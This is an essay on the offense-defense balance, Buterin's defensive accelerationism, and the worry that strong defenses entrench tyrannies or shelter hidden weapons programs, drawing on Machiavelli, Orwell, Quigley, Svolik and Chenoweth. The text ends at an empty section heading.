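# Defense dominance, impregnable tyrannies and hidden weapons programs

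## Why defense is thought to favor free societies

The offense-defense balance, an idea from the study of war, compares the resources needed to attack something successfully with those needed to protect it. Defense dominance means that protection takes far fewer resources than attack. Mountains, oceans and fortifications have all created it in some places. Some technologists now want to create it deliberately, against epidemics and computer intrusions as well as armies. They expect it to help freedom as well as safety, because small and unusual societies can survive where conquest is hard. There are two serious objections. A strong defense also protects an oppressive government from the people who would remove it, and it protects anyone preparing a dangerous weapon from the people who would stop them. If both objections hold, a well-defended world needs some substitute for revolution, foreign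 intervention and strikes on weapons sites.

### What the balance measures

In *Offense, Defense, and the Causes of War*, Van Evera (1998) calls the political scientist Robert Jervis's "Cooperation under the Security Dilemma" (1978) the classic work on the topic. A security dilemma arises when a state that arms for its own safety makes its neighbors less safe, so they arm too. Its severity depends on the offense-defense balance, which is whether it is easier to take a rival's territory (offense has the advantage) or to hold one's own (defense has the advantage).

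Suppose a $100 million garrison can hold a mountain pass, and an attacker needs $300 million of forces to take it. The balance is 3 to 1 in favor of defense. If the attacker adds $30 million and the ratio stays the same, the defender can offset this with another $10 million. A country with a little over a third of its neighbor's budget can keep the pass even if the neighbor spends everything on the assault. On an open plain, where a dollar of attack cancels a dollar of defense, the same country would lose. Glaser and Kaufmann, in *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, define the balance as the ratio of the cost of the forces the attacker needs to take territory to the cost of the forces the defender has deployed.

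Van Evera notes that conquering is almost never easier than defending, so he uses "offense dominant" to mean only that conquest is easier than usual. A weak state's safety depends on how much stronger an attacker must be to conquer it. If attackers need a 3-to-1 advantage, a state can fall from twice its rival's strength to half of it and still be safe, but if they need only 1.5 to 1, the same decline leaves it open to conquest.

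In this literature, "defense" also includes deterrence. Van Evera counts thermonuclear weapons as an overwhelming gain for the defense, even though nobody can reliably stop a large nuclear attack, because a state that expects ruin in return does not attack. A regime may therefore be safe from invasion because it can threaten retaliation, even if it could not block an attack.

The balance between offense and defense is specific to a pair of opponents and what they are fighting over. A country may be separated from one neighbor by mountains and from another by a plain. It may be able to defend its capital cheaply but be unable to hold its outlying provinces. The balance can also depend on which of the two opponents attacks, if one has spent its money on fortresses and the other on bombers. It varies with the weapon too, since a wall that stops tanks does not stop a virus. The death toll of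 wars is a poor gauge of the balance, because strong defenses may discourage wars but can also prolong those that do start, as the trenches did in the First World War.

Even for a fixed pair, the ratio can change with the amount of money spent. *How Does the Offense-Defense Balance Scale?* (2019) models ground invasions and cyberattacks that exploit undiscovered software flaws. In both models, growing investment favors the attacker when spending is low and the defender once it is high enough. The attacker gains at first by exploiting places that the defender has covered thinly. So a technology that makes a rich country nearly impossible to invade may do much less for a poor one that can afford only patchy coverage, and poor countries are the ones that advocates of defense most want to protect.

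### From hard conquest to many societies

The case for thinking that defense favors freedom runs through four premises.

1. Where protection costs much less than attack, most attacks fail, and rulers who expect to fail seldom try.
2. Small and weak societies therefore survive, without having to conquer their neighbors or submit to a protector.
3. Because they survive, many forms of government exist side by side. This is pluralism: a world of many independent societies with no single ruler over all of them.
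4. Some of those societies are free, and they can flourish because survival does not oblige them to give up their freedom.

The theory of war gives good support to the claim that attacks become rarer. Van Evera argues that when conquest is hard, even aggressive states hold back because they expect heavy losses or failure. States with secure borders have less need for buffer territory. They also have less reason to interfere in other countries' internal affairs, because hostile governments nearby can do them less harm. Striking first brings little advantage. This all assumes that governments know how strong the defense is. In 1914 many leaders did not, and they sent their armies against machine guns and barbed wire expecting a short, decisive war. Van Evera finds that what governments believe about the balance between offense and defense affects the risk of war even more than the balance itself.

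Van Evera also gives a reason to be less certain that small societies would survive. A state that feels safe behind its own defenses has less incentive to rescue others, so an aggressor can take its victims one at a time, which is much easier than fighting them together. He thinks the other effects of a strong defense outweigh this one. He may be right about how often wars happen overall, but a small country whose neighbors stay out of a war could still be conquered.

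Once small societies survive, pluralism follows almost directly. The last step, to freedom, is the hardest to support with evidence, though there is a plausible mechanism. Where conquest is easy, governments keep large standing armies, conduct foreign policy in secret and leave decisions to a small circle. Without that danger, a government loses its best excuse for all three. But Van Evera uses Europe since 1789, ancient China and the United States since 1789 to test whether his theory explains war, not whether safe countries become freer. For that claim, the argument has so far relied on historical examples.

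### Defensive accelerationism and its examples

Vitalik Buterin, a programmer who co-founded the Ethereum blockchain, turned the argument into a program for technology in *My techno-optimism* (2023). He called it d/acc, or defensive accelerationism. The "acc" comes from effective accelerationism, a movement that wants faster technological progress in almost every field. Buterin shares much of the movement's enthusiasm but thinks the direction of progress matters as well as the speed. The "d" also stands for decentralization, democracy and "differential", meaning that people should speed up some technologies ahead of others. Oxford researchers had already described this general principle as differential technology development.

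The program covers four areas. Large-scale physical defense includes missile shields, though Buterin considers resilient infrastructure more underrated. Most deaths in a nuclear war would probably come from broken supply chains, so a village's ability to produce its own food and power is a form of defense. Defense against disease includes air filtering, early detection and quick vaccines. He divides digital defense into two areas by how easily people can agree on who the attacker is. Cyber defense covers clear cases, such as someone breaking into another person's accounts, while "info-defense" covers harder ones, such as disputed claims and misinformation.

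The political claim grew stronger between Buterin's two main essays. In 2023 he wrote that a world that favors defense makes it easier for open and freedom-respecting government to thrive. In *d/acc* (2025) he describes the link as inherent. He argues that decentralized, democratic and liberal structures do best when defense is easy, and that when defense is hard, the likely result is a war of all against all that settles into rule by the strongest. He also insists that the new defenses must not depend on giving central authorities more power. He wants defense modeled on Switzerland and explicitly rejects the model of feudal lords' castles.

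*Would concentration of power be bad, given offense-dominant weapons?*, a forum post, raises a similar fear that such weapons will concentrate power, but through a deliberate policy of nonproliferation rather than the long fight Buterin expects. It assumes that the most destructive future technologies will be impossible or hopelessly expensive to defend against, so the only realistic control is to keep them from spreading. It forecasts that the United States and China will nationalize the first laboratories to build superintelligent AI and use their head start to deny everyone else the means of attack. On either account, anyone who wants many independent societies has reason to hope that effective defense is possible.

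Buterin's historical evidence is mostly geographical. His main case is Switzerland, which gives wide powers to its cantons and settles major questions by referendum. He credits its survival partly to shrewd politics and partly to the Alps. In a 2024 interview for the 80,000 Hours podcast, *Vitalik Buterin on defensive acceleration and how to regulate AI*, he notes that the Nazis surrounded the country for years without taking it. He also cites Zomia, the highlands of Southeast Asia where, as James C. Scott describes in *The Art of Not Being Governed*, people long lived beyond the reach of states. Buterin credits much of this to the mountains. His discussion of island states draws on the historian Sarah Paine, who contrasts maritime powers with continental ones. A country protected by the sea can live by trade, and on this view it tends to become more open-minded and democratic. His contrasting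 example is the flat, open Mongolian steppe, where the ruling attitude was "conquer or be conquered".

These cases show that a free society can survive because of its terrain, but they are weaker evidence that terrain makes a society free. Van Evera lists Italy among the countries with formidable natural frontiers, yet it spent two decades under Mussolini. Japan was an island state when its army was overrunning China in the 1930s. Britain, which Buterin cites for its love of liberty, was also an empire, and being hard to invade left it free to conquer as well as trade. The navy it needed to keep its sea lanes open was large enough to threaten every other country with valuable trade.

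Freedom may have helped to make Switzerland defensible, as well as the other way round. Van Evera observes that Switzerland can plan to defend itself by arming its citizens because its government is popular, whereas ancient Sparta could not, since the people it armed might have turned on it. He thinks that popular government has on balance strengthened the defense since about 1800, when cheap weapons suited to guerrilla fighting began to appear. His argument concerns resistance by a whole people, however, and a government that can defend itself with machines and a small loyal staff does not need to be popular.

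Zomia's highlands protected people from any state, including the one that claimed to rule them, whereas the Alps protect the Swiss state from other states. Anyone who counts both as "defense" has to specify who is being protected, which Buterin tries to do with his condition about central authorities.

Defense can also lose its advantage. The summary accompanying the 80,000 Hours interview traces defensive acceleration back to the Mohists, a school in ancient China that helped cities build better walls and fortifications. Their work reduced the toll of invasion until siege technology overtook it. Buterin is wary of the military part of his program. He says in the interview that making every island impossible to attack might be good, but that military technology can easily have unintended consequences. He also distrusts plans that depend on one particular power staying both good and dominant.

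### Two objections

The first objection is that defense does not favor free societies, even if attacks fail, small societies survive and many kinds of government exist side by side. The defenses that protect a democracy from invasion also prevent outsiders from liberating a dictatorship, and if the same technology protects the dictator at home, it stops rebellions too. The result may be an impregnable tyranny, an oppressive regime that no subject, insider or outsider can remove. The restraint that helps keep the peace when conquest is hard also does harm here, because states with little urge to interfere abroad will not rescue a foreign dictator's victims.

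This problem grows over time. Free societies sometimes fall from within, to a coup or to an elected leader who refuses to leave office. Where tyrannies also fall, the gains can offset these losses, but not if shields keep tyrannies from falling. If every society starts out free, each free society has a 1 percent chance per decade of becoming a tyranny, and no tyranny ever ends, then about two societies in five are tyrannies after five hundred years, and the share keeps rising. These figures are invented, but the share would rise with any other constant chance above zero. The objection therefore challenges the fourth premise, that free societies flourish in a well-defended world, because each may be safe from its neighbors and still eventually be lost to its own rulers.

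The second objection is to the first premise, that attacks fail. Defenses work against the weapons their builders had in mind. If outsiders can neither see past those defenses nor break them, a government or private group inside can work on a weapon that no existing defense will stop, such as an engineered disease that spreads before anyone notices it. Defense dominance may therefore allow a later attack to succeed.

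Van Evera gives two reasons why a strong defense discourages preventive war, which a state starts to stop a rival from growing stronger. The threatened state can defend itself later, so it has no need to strike now, and a strike now would probably fail. If the rival is developing a weapon that defeats all defenses, the threatened state can no longer count on defending itself later. It then has good cause to strike now, but the strike would still probably fail.

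Pluralism adds to the danger because every independent society is one more place where such work could go on. If, to use invented numbers again, 200 societies each had an independent one-in-a-thousand chance per year of releasing something catastrophic, the chance that at least one would do so within a decade would be about 86 percent. A tyranny mostly harms the people inside it, at least while its neighbors' shields hold, but a single successful hidden program could destroy the free societies along with the rest.

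## Shields for rulers and shields for subjects

A device that keeps invaders out can also make it easier for a government to oppress its people. A garrison that holds a mountain pass against a foreign army can put down a tax revolt in the valley below, and it can close the pass to families who want to leave.

Scholars of war developed the idea of an offense-defense balance for the boundary between states. It also applies to the boundary between a government and the people it rules, and to the boundary between individuals, where defenses include door locks and vaccines. The defender may have the advantage at one of these boundaries and not at the others. A ruler's shield is a defense that protects those in power from their subjects, their rivals or foreign states. A subject's shield is a defense that individuals or small groups can use against anyone, including their own government, as people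 once used the highlands of Zomia.

### Strongholds inside the walls

In *Politics*, Aristotle matches a city's strongholds to its constitution. An acropolis, a fortified height inside the city, suits an oligarchy or a monarchy. A plain suits a democracy, and several strong places suit an aristocracy. He does not give his reasons, but they are probably that one man or a few families can hold a single height against everyone who lives below it, that several heights let several great families hold out against each other, and that level ground gives nobody such a refuge.

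In the same chapter, Aristotle recommends walls around the whole city. These protect everyone in the city from foreigners, whereas an acropolis protects some residents from the others. He calls the view that brave citizens need no walls out of date, because siege engines have improved and besiegers may be too strong for any amount of courage. He also argues that walls give citizens a choice between staying inside and marching out to fight.

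In *The Prince*, Machiavelli turned this into advice for rulers. A prince who fears his own people more than foreigners should build fortresses, and one who fears foreigners more should do without them. A fortress restrains people who might rebel and shelters the prince if they do. Machiavelli thought a fortress had helped only one ruler of his own time, Caterina Sforza, the Countess of Forlì. After her husband's murder, she held out against a popular attack until help came from Milan, and she recovered her state.

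Even so, Machiavelli thought that a prince's best fortress was to avoid the people's hatred, because a people in revolt will always find foreigners to help them. The countess's fortress protected her when foreigners could not help the rebels, but it was of little use later, when Cesare Borgia attacked and the people sided with him. Machiavelli's warning to hated princes therefore depends on foreigners being able to cross the border. If Borgia had been unable to reach Forlì, the fortress might have been enough. A regime with a strong frontier and a strong citadel has much less to fear from its people's hatred than the princes Machiavelli was advising.

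### Cheap weapons and expensive ones

In *You and the Atom Bomb* (1945), George Orwell proposed that ages in which the dominant weapon is expensive or hard to make tend to be ages of despotism. When the dominant weapon is cheap and simple, ordinary people have a chance, but only as long as the strong can't counter it. He called tanks, battleships and bombing planes tyrannical weapons, and rifles, muskets, longbows and hand grenades democratic ones.

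Orwell credited the musket with the success of the American and French revolutions. The later rifle was more complex but still cheap and easy to smuggle, so Boers, Moroccans and Abyssinians could fight for their independence, sometimes successfully. After that, he thought, every military advance favored governments over individuals and industrial countries over poor ones. He counted five states able to wage a major war in 1939 and three in 1945. He expected the atomic bomb, which only three or four countries seemed able to build, to continue the trend. Its owners would become impregnable tyrannies. They would be unable to conquer one another and would probably agree tacitly not to use the bomb against each other, and their subjects would lose all power to revolt.

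He was right that the bomb makes its owners very hard to invade, but he did not explain well how it would stop a revolt. Quigley (1983), in *Introduction to Weapons Systems and Political Stability*, distinguishes weapons that can only destroy from those that can compel. A policeman can use a baton to make a prisoner get into a vehicle, because he can vary the blow from a light tap to a knockout, whereas a hand grenade can only kill the prisoner. By this standard the atomic bomb is a very poor tool for governing people, and a government that used it on a rebellious capital would destroy what it wanted to keep. The bomb helps a tyrant mainly by deterring foreigners who might otherwise help a revolt.

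### Why castles produced many lords and little freedom

In a posthumous study, the American historian Carroll Quigley classified weapons along two axes, which together explain more than Orwell's rule about cost.

A weapons system is defensive to the extent that it lets its owners refuse an order and keep refusing. When defense is strong, political units become smaller and more numerous. If it stays strong for long enough, public authority can disappear, as Quigley thought it did in Europe around 1000 BC and again around AD 1000. When offense is strong, rulers can enforce their orders over wider areas and states grow. The sociologist Stanislav Andreski had already argued something similar in *Military Organization and Society* (1954). According to Liberty and Power's *Stanislav Andreski* (2005), he held that an advantage for attack tends to concentrate power and an advantage for defense tends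 to disperse it.

The other axis runs from amateur to specialist. An amateur weapon costs an ordinary man no more than a year's savings, and he can learn to use it in weeks or months. Specialist weapons are expensive and require long training. Men are roughly equal in power when the best weapons are amateur ones, and a minority cannot easily force its rule on the majority, but governments tend to become authoritarian when the best weapons are specialist ones.

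Quigley dated the swings on each axis separately. Combining his dates gives four kinds of political order.

| | Amateur weapons | Specialist weapons |
|---|---|---|
| **Defense strong** | Small groups of rough equals, as in the Stone Age | Many small lordships, as in Europe around AD 1000 |
| **Offense strong** | Growing states whose citizen soldiers have political rights, as in classical Greece and republican Rome | Large authoritarian states, as in the Bronze Age empires and, in Quigley's view, the blocs of the mid-twentieth century |

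The castle was a defensive and specialist weapon. According to Quigley, the castle and the armored knight were the two supreme weapons in Europe around 1100. Fewer than one man in a hundred could afford them, and both took years of training to use well. In much of northwest Europe, more than a hundred peasants worked to support each mounted fighter.

Suppose a king demands taxes from a lord with a castle. The lord shuts his gates, and the king must choose between a long siege and going without the money. If he usually goes without, the lord is independent in practice. The lord then demands grain from a village. The villagers have no walls or warhorses and no time to train, so they can refuse only until his horsemen arrive. Because lords can defend themselves against the king but villagers can't defend themselves against lords, the result is pluralism among rulers, while most people are no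 freer than under one king. Even if every mounted fighter had owned a castle, only about one person in a hundred could have refused an order.

The decline of the castle did not free the peasants either, because the weapons that defeated it belonged to other rulers. Quigley dates the arrival of gunpowder to about 1350 and says that it had made private castles obsolete by 1580. But guns remained expensive and hard to use for more than four hundred years, so the advantage passed to rulers who could pay for them. In his foreword to the book, reproduced in part on the blog Isegoria, Harry J. Hogan describes 1520 to 1800 as a period of mercenaries, muskets, pikes and artillery under dynastic monarchs.

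### Rifles and democracy

Quigley's best example of an amateur weapon is the American firearm of about 1880. An ordinary man could buy a Winchester rifle or a Colt revolver for not much more than $100 and learn to use it within weeks, and no government had anything better. Quigley thought this equality in weapons encouraged majority rule, as it had in ancient Athens and Rome.

The dates fit Quigley's theory only loosely. He says majority rule became established in England, western Europe and America between 1830 and 1870, before his golden age of amateur weapons. He can point to earlier signs, such as the American victory at Saratoga and the success of French citizen armies over professional ones. Later events are harder to explain. He thought that machine guns, tanks and aircraft had returned power to specialists and that politics had been turning authoritarian since 1934. Yet democracy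 spread widely after 1945 while the best weapons became even more expensive. Between 1989 and 1991 most of the communist governments of eastern Europe fell with little fighting, although they had many tanks.

A further objection comes from a commenter on *Democracy Dies With The Rifleman*, a forum post that recounts the usual story of gunpowder shifting power from knights to the masses. The commenter points out that longbows, pikes and guns had ended the dominance of mounted cavalry by about 1500, yet democracy had not followed. Quigley can partly answer this because he classes the infantry of that period as specialists. The objection is more serious for Orwell, who names the longbow as a democratic weapon. Longbows were cheap, but archers needed years of practice, and England in the age of the longbow was a monarchy in which few people had any say.

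Another commenter argues that liberty arises when the most effective soldiers come from a well-trained middle class that is large enough to need a vote to find out what it wants, and educated enough to organize and demand it. In this view, the usual story is also wrong to credit untrained, interchangeable recruits, who are easy to replace. The heavy infantry of Athens fits the commenter's description. So, in a different way, do the skilled rowers from the middle and lower classes who powered the city's warships, called triremes. No rower could have afforded a trireme, so the city's dependence on its rowers explains their political influence better than the price of the weapon does. Athens was still a limited democracy, in which only about 10 to 20 percent of the residents were citizens.

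Andreski's best-known idea, the military participation ratio, applies to both the infantry and the rowers. The ratio is the share of a population that takes part in war. He argued that inequality falls as this share rises, because rulers have to reward the people they rely on. But wide participation can coexist with dictatorship, as the huge conscript armies of the twentieth century showed.

The type of regime may also determine who is armed, rather than the reverse. Reason's *Marxists* (1985) compares the number of full-time soldiers per thousand people in Marxist and non-Marxist countries, and argues that the structure of a regime shapes the size and character of its armed forces. Machiavelli likewise expected rulers to decide whom to arm. He advised a new prince to arm his subjects, because that would make them loyal, but to disarm the people of a province he had just annexed. Where citizens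 are both armed and free, their government may have armed them because it was already popular, as Van Evera suggested of Switzerland.

The post offers two other explanations for the rise of democracy. People are more willing to pay higher taxes to a state they regard as their own. Democracies also have fewer civil wars, because a movement strong enough to win one can usually win an election instead. Both explanations, like the trireme, suggest that rulers have to bargain with people whose cooperation they need. Cheap weapons can increase the number of such people, but so can a government's need for taxpayers or skilled workers.

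Automation could reduce that number. The post warns that robot soldiers may follow orders that human soldiers would refuse, and that finding and killing dissenters may take fairly few resources. It compares this to an old imperial practice of recruiting police from a different ethnic group than the people they controlled, so that they would be more willing to use violence. One commenter doubts that robots would be enough, because insurgents can deny a ruler most of an area's resources. In this commenter's view, no practical number of robots could secure a mine against a truly hostile population unless the ruler was willing to kill or drive out the people living there. Another commenter replies that the outcome depends mainly on this willingness. If robots ran the mine, a ruler would lose less by getting rid of the inhabitants, and only his conscience or his fear of outsiders would restrain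 him.

### Threatening rulers or hiding from them

A rival theory holds that subjects' freedom depends much more on being able to threaten their rulers than on being able to hide from them. The strong can nearly always find some way to hurt the weak, whatever the balance between offense and defense, but they hold back when the weak can hurt them in return. A knight has a reason to win peasants over if they can easily learn to shoot him, but if they can only hide, he can keep looking for them.

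This argument is mainly about encryption, which makes a message unreadable to anyone without the key. Even if nobody can break the code, the police can beat the key out of its owner. The owner can try to hide that there is a secret, but this takes extraordinary care because the authorities can look for statistical patterns in people's behavior. Even installing Tor, a program for anonymous browsing, without being noticed is harder than it sounds.

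In a 1961 passage that the Independent Institute (1983) reproduces, Quigley similarly hoped for new weapons and tactics so cheap and easy to use that guerrillas could make weapons of mass destruction futile. He thought this could revive democracy and political decentralization.

The theory explains why a lord could ignore his peasants and why Athens could not ignore its rowers. But it leaves out the threat that people pose to one another. Anyone with a weapon that threatens the government can also threaten the neighbors, and widespread weapons may lead to guerrilla war without bringing democracy, as in Somalia or Afghanistan. Orwell wrote that if atomic bombs had been as cheap and easy to make as bicycles or alarm clocks, they might have ended the centralized police state, but they might also have plunged the world back into barbarism. The case for arming subjects gets weaker as weapons become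 more destructive, because a society that can survive a large number of rifles in private hands might not survive the same number of engineered diseases.

The theory also underestimates how much a threat depends on secrecy. People who want to challenge a government have to find each other and agree on a plan before the police arrest them, and private communication helps them do this. The police can force one suspect to give up an encryption key, but forcing a million people to do so would take an enormous number of officers, whereas a few computers can read a million unencrypted messages. Encryption therefore protects a population from mass surveillance much better than it protects any one suspect. But encryption alone does not remove a ruler, and people who can only hide still depend on somebody else to do that.

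### Tools that preserve whatever exists

Another objection to defensive technology is that it preserves the status quo, whether good or bad. Some defensive tools ensure that a planned action takes place, while others warn people of what is coming or help them recover after a shock. They can be useful even without a human enemy, as when a sprinkler system protects a building from an accidental fire. Nearly everyone wants protection from fires, diseases and breakdowns, so tools for these purposes are rarely controversial. Defenses against people who want to change a political system are more controversial, because some may see those people as liberators.

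Research on making AI models robust against jailbreaking, which means tricking a model into breaking its rules, can protect dictators as well as the public. Robustness helps keep criminals from misusing powerful systems. But suppose a dictator has a monitoring model installed on every computer in the country and uses AI agents to remove unwelcome opinions from the internet. If the models are robust, subjects who want to create a place online to plan an uprising cannot trick them into ignoring it. The researchers may not have intended this, but once they publish their methods they have little control over who uses them.

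A defensive tool preserves whatever its user is protecting, which may be a threat to the government. Dissidents can use encryption to protect a banned newspaper, for example, and the newspaper may help bring the government down. The objection that defensive tools could make tyrannies impregnable is strongest for tools that only a government can use, or that a government can deny to its opponents.

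### A test for defensive devices

To tell rulers' shields from subjects' shields, it helps to ask who can afford the device, who can switch it off, and whether it works against the user's own government.

| Device | Who can afford it | Who can switch it off | Does it work against one's own government? |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Castle** | A lord | The lord and his garrison | For the lord against his king, but not for the peasants |
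| **Rifle** | Most households in a country like the United States around 1880 | The owner, or police who seize it or cut off ammunition | Yes for large numbers acting together, if the government has no answer to it |
| **Air filter** | Many households, schools and small businesses | The owner, or whoever controls the power supply | Against a germ from any source, but not against arrest |
| **Encryption** | Almost anyone with a phone or computer | The user, or whoever controls the device | Against interception, but not against a forced confession |
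| **Missile defense** | Rich states | The government and its military | No |
| **Automated police force** | A government or a very large organization | Whoever controls its command system | No, because the government uses it on its subjects |

Encryption and air filters are the closest things to shields for subjects, but both are narrow. An air filter protects people from their neighbors' infections without giving anyone a new way to hurt them, but it neither weakens nor strengthens a tyrant's police. Encryption is more useful against a government but easier to undermine. A state that can require a monitoring program on every phone can read messages before the phone encrypts them, so people need some control over their devices as well as the code.

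A rifle's value against a government depends on the government's own weapons. In 1880 a group of citizens with Winchesters had weapons as good as any army's. The same rifles are worth much less against armored vehicles and aircraft, although guerrillas have continued to inflict heavy losses on occupying armies.

Missile defense is a shield for rulers because the government controls it, but it can also protect the public. In a democracy, voters have some control over the government and good reason to want protection from foreign missiles. In a dictatorship, missile defense makes the regime safer from the foreign powers that Machiavelli expected to help rebels, although it does not help the police arrest people.

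An automated police force can protect a ruler from his subjects, and unlike a nuclear arsenal, it can adjust how much force it uses. A human police force or army depends on thousands of people, any of whom can refuse to fire on a crowd, but if a few officials control the machines, only those officials can refuse.

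## How dictatorships fall, and which routes a shield closes

A ruler with an automated police force no longer has to worry that his officers will refuse to fire on a crowd. How much this prolongs his rule depends on what usually removes dictators, and crowds have not been the main danger to most of them.

### Who removes dictators

In *The Politics of Authoritarian Rule* (2012), the political scientist Milan Svolik counted the ways dictators lost power from 1946 to 2008. He included 303 authoritarian leaders who held office for at least a day and lost it by non-constitutional means. He excluded those who died naturally in office and those who left through an election, a vote of a ruling body or hereditary succession.

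| How the leader lost power | Leaders | Share |
|---|---|---|
| **Coup** | 205 | 68% |
| **Popular uprising** | 32 | 11% |
| **Transition to democracy under public pressure** | 30 | 10% |
| **Assassination** | 20 | 7% |
| **Foreign intervention** | 16 | 5% |

Svolik defines a coup as removal by insiders, such as other members of the government or officers of the army and security forces. Insiders therefore removed more than two-thirds of these dictators. The public forced out about a fifth, counting uprisings and transitions together, and foreign powers removed only 16 leaders in six decades.

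How often dictators fall by each route changes over time. Lawfare's *The Rising Threat of Revolt in Autocracies*, written after the Arab Spring of 2011, describes popular revolt as a growing danger to autocrats, who had long had more to fear from coups. Coups have also returned since then. Nine African countries have had successful coups since 2019, report staff of Freedom House, an American organization that rates countries' political rights and civil liberties, in HeraldNet's *It's a free country — for 21 percent of the world* (2026).

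### What closing a route is worth

Each of the five routes can be treated as a yearly risk. Geddes, Wright and Frantz (2014), in *New Data Set*, put the average time to a dictator's ouster at about seven years. If the risk is constant, the chance of removal is one in seven each year, or about 14.3 percent. Splitting that total by Svolik's shares gives 9.7 percentage points for coups, 1.5 for uprisings, 1.4 for transitions, 0.9 for assassinations and 0.8 for foreign intervention. Once some routes are closed, the expected length of rule in years is one divided by the sum of the remaining risks.

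| Routes still open | Yearly risk of removal | Expected length of rule |
|---|---|---|
| All five | 14.3% | 7 years |
| All except foreign intervention | 13.5% | 7.4 years |
| All except foreign intervention and uprisings | 12.0% | 8.3 years |
| Transitions, assassinations and foreign intervention | 3.1% | 32 years |
| Transitions and assassinations | 2.4% | 42 years |

The figures are only illustrative, because the two sources define removal differently and Geddes and colleagues leave foreign invasions out of their failure rates. By these figures, a perfect defense against foreigners adds less than five months to the average dictator's rule, but if he can also stop coups and uprisings, he can expect to rule about six times as long as before.

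The same defense against foreigners is worth much more to a ruler who is already safe at home. If coups and uprisings are impossible, foreign intervention accounts for about a quarter of the remaining risk, and removing it adds ten years. A strong border and a loyal police force therefore protect a ruler more together than the sum of what each does alone.

Few rulers would live through all 42 years, but a dictator's death or removal often leaves the regime in place. When Islamic extremists assassinated President Anwar Sadat of Egypt in 1981, Hosni Mubarak, a member of his inner circle, took over and the regime continued. Geddes and colleagues find that dictatorships survive the dictator's fall about half the time, and that regimes last about twice as long as individual leaders.

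The calculation's main weakness is that it also assumes the routes are independent, so that closing one leaves the risk from the others unchanged. Egypt's generals pushed Mubarak out in 2011, but they did so after weeks of mass protest. In Truthdig's *Global Lessons on Rebuilding American Democracy*, researchers describe their study of businesses, unions, security forces and faith groups under dictatorships and backsliding democracies. They report that these groups more often stop complying when protest is broad and when they have close social ties to the opposition. If a quarter of Svolik's coups would have failed without a crowd in the streets, a ruler who had shut out foreigners and made uprisings impossible could expect to rule for 10.4 years instead of 8.3.

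Dependence can also shorten a ruler's time in office. Officers who have no hope of staging a coup may try assassination instead, and a ruler who no longer fears his colleagues may treat them so badly that they take the risk. Svolik's totals do not show which effect is larger.

The risk of ouster also varies by type of dictatorship. In the data that Geddes and colleagues use, it is about 5 percent a year for monarchs and 16 to 20 percent for leaders of military regimes. A typical monarch can expect to rule for about twenty years, even without new technology.

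### What follows a fall

Blocking a dictator's removal harms freedom most if his removal would have led to something better. Geddes and colleagues examined this with data on 280 autocratic regimes that existed between 1946 and 2010 in countries with more than a million people. They define a regime by the formal and informal rules that determine which group supplies the leaders and who influences policy. This lets them distinguish changes of leader, changes of regime and transitions to democracy.

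Only about 45 percent of leadership changes in these autocracies brought down the regime, and another autocracy replaced more than half of the regimes that fell. Fewer than a quarter of leadership changes therefore led to democracy. The odds of democracy improved after the Cold War, especially where a ruling party rather than one man had held power.

Fewer than one in five of the regimes that fell to coups, uprisings, insurgents or foreign invaders became democracies, compared with nearly three in four of those that ended through elections or rule changes made by insiders. Geddes and colleagues warn that they did not control for other causes. Countries whose dictators leave peacefully may have had stronger institutions to begin with, which could explain both the peaceful exit and the democracy that followed.

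On these figures, a ruler's shield would mostly prevent one autocracy from replacing another. This weakens the objection about impregnable tyranny, as long as peaceful exits remain possible. But rulers who agree to give up power often do so because they fear something worse. A military government may negotiate its departure to avoid a split in the army, and a ruling party may accept an honest election because it cannot keep putting down strikes. If shields make coups and uprisings hopeless, the people inside the regime lose much of their reason to negotiate.

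A personal dictator, who rules without strong constraints from a party or a military command, has another reason to hold on to power. After losing power, 69 percent of such leaders went into exile, went to prison or were killed by their opponents, compared with 37 percent of leaders in dominant-party regimes. Geddes and colleagues suggest that outsiders who want a personal dictator to leave may have to offer him safe exile. He has little reason to accept if nobody can threaten him at home.

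### The falling success rate of mass protest

Erica Chenoweth, a political scientist at Harvard, has compiled the best-known data on popular resistance. Chenoweth (2020), in *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance*, counts 628 mass campaigns between 1900 and 2019 that tried to remove a national leadership or win territorial independence. A campaign counts as a success if it achieved its goal within a year of its peak. Of the 565 that had ended, about 51 percent of nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with about 26 percent of violent ones.

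The success rate of nonviolent campaigns reached 65 percent in the 1990s but has been below 34 percent since 2010. Only 8 percent of armed campaigns have succeeded since 2010. Harvard Magazine's *The Harvard Professor Who Quantified Democracy* (2025) repeats the figure of under 34 percent for nonviolent movements. The Nonviolent Action Lab, which Chenoweth directs, estimates that about 90 percent of movements demanding democracy have been defeated since 2010. The two figures can both be right, because the Lab's estimate covers a narrower group than all campaigns against a government or an occupying power.

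In *How Strong Is the Evidence for Peaceful Resistance?*, Crabtree and Holbein (2026) re-analyzed the 2011 book in which Chenoweth and Maria Stephan argued that nonviolent resistance works better than violence. They report that the book misstated some results and that modest, reasonable changes to the statistical model alter others. They conclude that the evidence does not clearly show that peaceful campaigns are substantially more effective than violent ones. Their criticism does not settle whether both methods have become less effective.

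Digi24's *De ce protestele masive nu mai aduc democrația* reports on a separate study that supports the idea of a decline. Ida Rudolfsen, Marianne Dahl and two colleagues examined whether mass mobilization made a democratic transition more likely in autocracies between 1900 and 2019. They found a strong link only from the early 1980s until about 2011. Before that period, mass movements often brought down rulers without bringing democracy, as in Ethiopia in 1974, when a military dictatorship replaced the emperor. For 2011 to 2019, they found no systematic link between mass mobilization and regime collapse.

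In 2020 Chenoweth blamed the decline mainly on the movements. The average nonviolent campaign involved 2.7 percent of the population at its peak in the 1990s but only 1.3 percent after 2010, and organizers relied too much on street demonstrations at the expense of strikes and other noncooperation. By 2025 Chenoweth was giving more weight to the fact that fewer people were defecting from regimes, especially from the security forces. In Belgrade in 2000, police ignored an order to fire on demonstrators, and some later said they thought they had seen a friend or cousin in the crowd. Governments have since trained their forces to resist such feelings and purged officers whose loyalty they doubt.

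Automated police would have no family ties to protesters, which can lead human officers to defect. Governments have already reduced defections among human officers, so automation would extend this trend. Karpa, Klarl and Rochlitz (2021) argue in *Artificial Intelligence, Surveillance, and Big Data* that surveillance also protects governments by making it harder for people to organize.

Popular resistance still sometimes succeeds. Swissinfo's *How do autocracies and dictatorships come to an end?* points to Bangladesh, where student protests brought down Sheikh Hasina's government in 2024, and to Hungary, where voters removed Viktor Orbán in April 2026 after he had spent years weakening the country's democracy. In Madagascar, protests led President Andry Rajoelina to flee in October 2025, but the protesters needed soldiers' support to succeed, and an army colonel whose unit had sided with them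 then took power.

### What is lost when outsiders cannot intervene

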